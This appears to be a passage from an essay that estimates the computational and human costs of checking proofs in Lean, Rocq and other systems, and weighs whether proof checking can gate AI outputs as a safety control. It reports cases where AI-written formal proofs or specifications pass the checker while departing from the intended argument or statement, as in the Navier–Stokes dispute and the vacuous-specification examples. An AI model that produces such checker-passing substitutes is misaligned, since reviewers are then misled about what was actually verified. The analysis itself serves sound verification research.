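| Multivariate (translated into Rocq) | Over 20,000 theorems | 91 GB | 21 hours | Rocq; Intel i9-13950HX, 32 threads | 2026 |
| Mathlib (Lean) | 2.5 million lines | 5.9 GB export | 33.7 minutes of arena time | Official kernel; time calculated from instruction count | 2026 |

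The HOL Light and Isabelle times include running tactics, while the Metamath and Lean times cover only finished proofs. The Isabelle figure is also wall-clock time on several machines. *Isabelle technology for the Archive of Formal Proofs with application to MMT* (Wenzel, 2019) reports that a complete build of Isabelle and the archive took 1 hour 14 minutes and used more than 42 hours of processor time.

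Hardware can affect checking time as much as the choice of proof assistant does. *The Isabelle Community Benchmark* (Huch and Bode, 2022) collected 669 timings of the same Isabelle library on 54 types of processor. The times ranged from 107 seconds to over 11 hours, a factor of at least 370, although users' settings also differed.

According to the table, Lean's official kernel takes about 10,000 times as long to check Mathlib as Metamath Zero takes to check set.mm. Mathlib's export is about 170 times as large as the set.mm source, so the kernel takes about 60 times as long per megabyte. But nano-lean, the fastest Lean checker on Lean Kernel Arena, checks Mathlib in 63 seconds, about twice as long per megabyte as Metamath Zero. These comparisons are rough, because a megabyte holds different amounts of proof in the two formats and the times come from different kinds of measurement. Still,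 much of Lean's apparent disadvantage seems to come from the official kernel and the size of the library rather than from Lean's logic.

Carneiro made a similar comparison in 2019. Checking set.mm took 0.195 seconds, while compiling a standard library in Isabelle, Coq or Lean took an hour or more. He called the comparison unfair, and it is, because compiling a library also reruns its tactics.

### Why lines are a poor measure

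In the thread that Huch started, Huch agreed with Wheeler that line counts are a poor way to compare systems. Wheeler's example was that a line of Isabelle can consist of the command `blast`, which tells the system to find the proof again, while Metamath has to store every step of that proof. Theorem counts also depend on what is included. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) counts 28,229 theorems in set.mm, fewer than Wheeler reported over a year earlier, because it leaves out individual users' sections and some duplicates.

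Line counts can be misleading when comparing proofs in different proof assistants. *FormaTheoria* (2026) compares two proofs of the odd order theorem, a result about finite groups. The automatically generated Lean proof has 626,021 lines, and the Rocq proof has 40,549. The Lean count includes thousands of lines of material that the Rocq proof takes from a separate group theory library, which its developers built largely for this proof. *FormaTheoria* warns that the fifteenfold difference in length doesn't mean the Lean proof took fifteen times as much work.

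### One theorem, written by AI in Lean and Rocq

*A proof of the sharpness conjectures for all saturated fusion systems* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) provides the best direct comparison and also shows that AI can write large proofs outside Lean. Shengmin Zhang found a candidate proof of a conjecture about finite groups while working with ChatGPT. Baoyu Zhang then used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to formalise the main theorem in both Lean and Rocq, including the background theory missing from the existing libraries.

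| | Lean | Rocq |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 61,849 | 99,857 |
| Processor time to compile | 241 minutes | 196 minutes |
| Peak memory when compiling | 7.1 GB | 10.5 GB |
| Independent checker | nanoda | coqchk |
| Peak memory of that checker | 2.2 GB | 7.9 GB |

The Rocq version took 19% less processor time to compile, even though it has 61% more lines. The difference could easily come from the operating systems, since the Lean version ran under Windows and the Rocq version under Linux. Both compilations exclude the existing libraries. At 5 cents per core-hour, the Lean version costs about 20 cents to compile and the Rocq version about 16.

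The style of the code seems to matter much more than the choice between these two systems. The Lean version took about 65 processor-hours per million lines. Mathlib takes about 1.4, and the AI-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem takes at most 42.

Zhang and Zhang don't give the cost of the work by ChatGPT and Codex. If that work cost $100 for each version, finding and writing the proof would have cost about 500 times as much as compiling it in Lean and about 600 times as much as compiling it in Rocq.

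## Is checking cheap enough to gate what an AI produces?

Checking is cheap enough for most proofs. Checking 10,000 competition-sized proofs would cost about $9 a day in computation. Paying a person to spend ten minutes confirming that each accepted theorem expresses the intended claim would cost about a thousand times as much. Whether a gate is affordable therefore depends mostly on how often people have to read a new statement.

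### The argument for a gate

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that even the most intelligent AI can't prove a false theorem, and that inexpensive, reliable hardware can check its proofs. People could therefore demand a proof that an AI's output is safe and check it without knowing whether the AI shares their goals. A DNA synthesis machine, for example, would not run without a proof of safety.

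Tegmark and Omohundro's plan has four steps: discovering an algorithm, specifying what the code must do, writing the code, and proving that it meets the specification. AI would do most of this, but people would keep control of the specification, with AI helping them make it complete. The finished code would generally not be a neural network, because they expect neural networks to be too messy to verify. The plan extends an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis called proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that it is safe to run.

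*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a more general design with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The world model adds to the human work because somebody has to confirm that it is accurate.

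Others make the same case for ordinary software. Martin Kleppmann argues in *Prediction* (2025) that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again. In Lorica's interview *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (2026), De Moura likewise bases the case for Lean on its kernel and independent checkers.

Some critics doubt that the proofs can exist. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who suspects that a provably safe general AI would need an infeasible amount of computation. Goertzel also notes that a proof based on current physics could become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. If the first objection is right, a gate for such systems would take little computation to run but would never release anything. AI has since produced far larger proofs than anyone had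 in 2020, but they concern mathematics and conventional programs, so they don't settle whether that objection is right. The objection about physics applies to any proof about a drone or a laboratory, however easy the proof is to check.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work at the software verification company Runtime Verification, welcome AI-written proofs as a way to find bugs. But they argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, most of the difficulty moves to specifying the right property and modelling the program accurately.

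### A budget for one day

Suppose a gate receives 10,000 proofs a day, similar to the requests in AXLE's test, where 5.8% passed. It runs a quick check on every proof, which takes 9.2 seconds on average. The 580 that pass then go through `comparator`, which takes 151 seconds on average. The gate also runs the five other kernels from Lean's paranoid mode. On Mathlib, all six kernels together take 4.5 times as long as the official kernel alone, so the budget multiplies the whole `comparator` time by 4.5, which probably overstates the cost. The 0.5% of submissions that are slow get an extra hour each. A core-hour costs 5 cents, as before.

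| Work | Core-hours per day | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check of 10,000 submissions | 26 | $1.30 |
| `comparator` on the 580 that pass | 24 | $1.20 |
| Five more kernels on those 580 | 85 | $4.30 |
| An extra hour for 50 slow submissions | 50 | $2.50 |
| Total | 185 | $9.30 |

The extra kernels are the largest item. Even running all six on every submission, valid or not, would cost only about $94 a day.

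Memory could raise the total cost by about half. If the price of a core-hour includes 4 GB of memory, six cores come with 24 GB, but six kernels running on them need about 45 GB to check all of Mathlib. Renting that much memory would nearly double the cost of the kernel checks and bring the total to about $14.

The total comes to about a tenth of a cent per submission, or 1.6 cents per accepted proof. These two figures can move in opposite directions. If only 10 of the 10,000 submissions were valid, the gate would run fewer strict checks, and the cost per submission would fall to 0.04 cents. But the cost per accepted proof would rise to 39 cents, because it would include the cost of rejecting 999 other submissions.

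A single huge submission can account for most of a day's checking cost. Building a project the size of the Fermat proof takes up to 563 core-hours, and running six kernels on it might add 30%, for a total of about 730 core-hours, or $37. That is four times the cost of everything else that day. A proof that consists mostly of calculation can cost far more. Checking Tomar's kernel-only proof about matrix multiplication would use almost eight years of the ordinary budget. A gate that accepts such work could charge the producer for long checks, since somebody who has spent $300,000 on a proof is unlikely to object to paying $37.

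Large proofs also need computers with a lot of memory. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that Buzzard's computer quickly ran out of memory on the Fermat proof, and that he could compile it only after Anthropic gave him access to a larger machine.

Delay depends on when the submissions arrive as well as on the total. The ordinary budget keeps about eight cores busy around the clock. If all 10,000 proofs arrived at once, eight cores would take a day to check them, while 185 cores would take about an hour and use the same number of core-hours. When there is no queue, a typical valid proof takes a second for the quick check and about a minute and a half for `comparator`.

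That is fast enough for a theorem or a software release, but too slow for a drone that has to approve its next movement. Tegmark and Omohundro allow for checking proofs either in advance or during actions. Checking in advance takes much less work if the same program makes many decisions, because the gate checks one proof that the program always obeys its rules, then lets it run without further proof checks.

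### Buzzard's four questions

The budget so far covers only the checks that machines can do. Buzzard's November 2026 post lists four questions to ask before believing that Lean has confirmed an AI's result. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* summarises all four and applies them to the Lean files on its website.

| Question | Who or what answers it | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement match the intended one? | Somebody who knows both Lean and the subject | Minutes to many hours of expert time |
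| Does the code compile? | Lean | Well under a cent for a competition proof, about $28 for Fermat |
| Does the proof use only the stated axioms? | Lean | Almost nothing once the code compiles |
| Does a second kernel accept the proof? | An independent checker | About 3% of a build, for Mathlib |

The first question can be hard even for a one-line statement. This definition, based on Buzzard's example, looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

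```lean
import Mathlib

def FermatAttempt : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, 2 < n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a definition because a statement can be well-formed without being true. People would soon notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement, but a mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous.

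Some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. A Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines that are not in Mathlib. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean. The file that states the theorem imports over 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which about 5,600 contain the relevant definitions. When Buzzard wrote, he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification.

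Nobody seems to have published timings for this kind of reading. If an expert reads 100 lines an hour and charges $100 an hour, the 5,600 lines take 56 hours and cost $5,600, about 200 times the cost of compiling the Fermat proof. Both rates are guesses, and a careful reader may well be slower. But the reader can skip nearly 98% of the imported code and all of the proof.

Reading each of the 580 proofs accepted per day in the budget for ten minutes would take 97 hours and cost $9,700. The corresponding computation costs $9.30.

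Buzzard says that by far the strongest evidence for Axiom's definitions is that Axiom proved the theorem from them. A complete classification is quite sensitive to mistakes, since leaving out a single group would make it false. Many other theorems would still hold under a bad definition, or become trivial because of one, so a proof isn't always such good evidence.

People have the least to read when a trusted statement of the theorem already exists. Mathlib contains a statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Anthropic used a comparator to confirm that Claude had proved exactly that statement, so nobody had to audit the definitions in 13 million lines of new code to know what the final theorem meant.

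If nobody compares the formal statement with the intended theorem, a gate can release a proof of the wrong theorem. According to Buzzard, 290 of the results that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4.

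Artificial Wasteland found the same kind of mistake on a smaller scale. Six kernels accepted all 26 of its Lean files, but 13 statements on its pages went beyond what the files proved. A new version of Lean also broke two files and changed the list of axioms for eight theorems. For one of these theorems, Lean had found a different library proof of a minor fact, and that proof used the standard axiom of choice. A gate that compared axiom lists exactly would have rejected the theorem after the upgrade, although its meaning and its own proof had not changed.

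Even a correct statement and a successful check don't satisfy everyone. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician writing on Proofs and Prompts, believes results verified in Lean but considers this basically an appeal to authority. He doesn't claim to know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them himself. For readers who want to understand a proof, checking can filter out wrong ones but doesn't reduce the time it takes to read the rest.

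Compared with ordinary refereeing, though, a gate saves a lot of human work. Buzzard told Anthropic that checking mathematics written by language models is typically led by people and extremely laborious, and that automatic formalization should reduce referees' work. The human labor needed to write formal proofs has already fallen sharply. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 work-years for roughly 500,000 lines.

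Hales also describes a project that aims to translate all known mathematics into formal code, whose founder asks people to imagine the next trillion lines. Compiling a trillion lines once would cost about $70,000 at Mathlib's rate and up to $2.1 million at the Fermat proof's rate. Having people read one line in a thousand, at 100 lines an hour, would take 10 million hours and cost $1 billion.

### The dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof

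In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) accept that OpenAI's Lean code establishes its Navier–Stokes theorem. They object to the mismatch mentioned earlier, which means Lean hasn't checked the argument in OpenAI's written paper.

The polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. In one example, ChatGPT was given an incorrect proof of this, which factors the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked for a Lean version of that argument. It instead returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Lean accepted it, but the written proof was still wrong.

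This happens because the AI revises the Lean code until Lean accepts it, and nothing requires the revisions to preserve the original argument. If that argument is wrong, the AI has to depart from it to succeed.

In the Navier–Stokes paper, one lemma controls the first *m* derivatives of a solution using *m* + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem is weaker because it needs *m* + 5. Both proofs sum over infinitely many frequencies, and the terms must shrink fast enough for the sum to be finite. The paper's proof uses terms that shrink like the inverse cube of the frequency, while the Lean proof uses the inverse fourth power, which requires another derivative. Elsewhere, the Lean proof uses different inequalities to control the effect of pressure and gets a different bound. Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether the written proof is correct.

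They don't say how many hours the comparison took, but describe it as delicate and highly time consuming. AI can make it faster. When they pointed ChatGPT at each suspicious passage, it identified the differences in just over three minutes. Someone still had to know which passages to check, and then confirm that ChatGPT was right.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, so no program can do it in all cases. This worst-case result doesn't establish how much work an ordinary paper would take.

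A practical gate would release only what Lean has checked. Readers could then use the theorem without comparing the two proofs, but they couldn't rely on the gate for the paper's lemma with *m* + 4 derivatives, because Lean never checked that lemma. The gate could require a matching Lean statement for every lemma in the paper, but people would then have many more statements to read.

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

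Software has a big advantage over research mathematics because many programs can share the same specification. Suppose an expert spends ten hours, or $1,000, reviewing a safety rule, and the gate then applies it to 580 accepted outputs a day for a year. The review costs about half a cent per output. A mathematician who proves a new theorem every time can't spread the cost of review this way.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem that takes advantage of this. Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The specifications came from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), software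 converted the tests, and Claude then proved that no input up to 64 MB could cause a crash. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, and prepared fixes.

People can review the conversion method once instead of reading a separate specification for every library. Working on compiled code also avoids a problem that Tolmach and Klaus describe, in which an AI writes its own simplified model of a program and then proves something about the model. But the property is narrow, since a library that never crashes can still give wrong answers.

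OpenNET reports that the proofs contain about 180 million lines of Rocq, or some 600,000 lines for a compiled program of 18,000 instructions. At $50 per million output tokens, just writing out the proofs would cost $90,000 at 10 tokens per line, or $4.1 million at the Fermat project's 460 tokens per line. The Rocq proof by Zhang and Zhang compiled at about 33 processor-hours per million lines. At that rate, checking all 180 million lines would take 5,900 processor-hours and cost about $300. By these rough estimates, writing the proofs would cost between 300 and 14,000 times as much as checking them.

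The checking estimate could be far off, because proofs about machine code may compile much more slowly than proofs about groups. If they took 100 times as long per line, one full check would cost about $30,000, a third of the lower estimate for writing the proofs.

Software also changes, so a gate has to check new versions. At the same Rocq rate, a program with 600,000 lines of proof takes about 20 core-hours, or $1, to check from scratch. Even if the work divides perfectly over 16 cores, the check takes more than an hour, which is acceptable before a release but annoying after every edit. Repairing the proof would probably cost much more than rechecking it. If Claude has to rewrite 5% of those lines after an edit, the repair costs about $690 at the Fermat rate.

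Proving that a program does its job correctly requires a more specific specification. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes a general-purpose AI that converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved the code correct for every possible input. Later testing found two bugs outside what the proofs covered: a denial-of-service weakness that no specification had ruled out, and a memory error in the C++ runtime that Lean programs depend on.

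An AI could also write the specifications, which would remove most of the human work if people could trust the results. The evidence is mixed. *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* reports that Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems in CLEVER, a benchmark of programs to write and verify in Lean. For harder mathematics, Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which an agent got 89.5% of its graduate-level statements to compile, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. If both figures are shares of all the statements, about a third of those that compiled were unfaithful.

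The mistakes can be easy to miss. In an example that Tolmach and Klaus take from the benchmark FaithformBench, a model had to formalize the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The model declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the formal statement is vacuously true, and Lean will accept a proof of it.

If an AI wrote a new specification for each of the gate's 580 accepted outputs, about 7 specifications a day would be bad at an error rate of 1.2%, and about 190 at an error rate of one third. Another AI could review them, but in one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, AI judges missed a quarter of the failures. At that rate, about 2 bad specifications a day would go undetected at the lower error rate and nearly 50 at the higher one.
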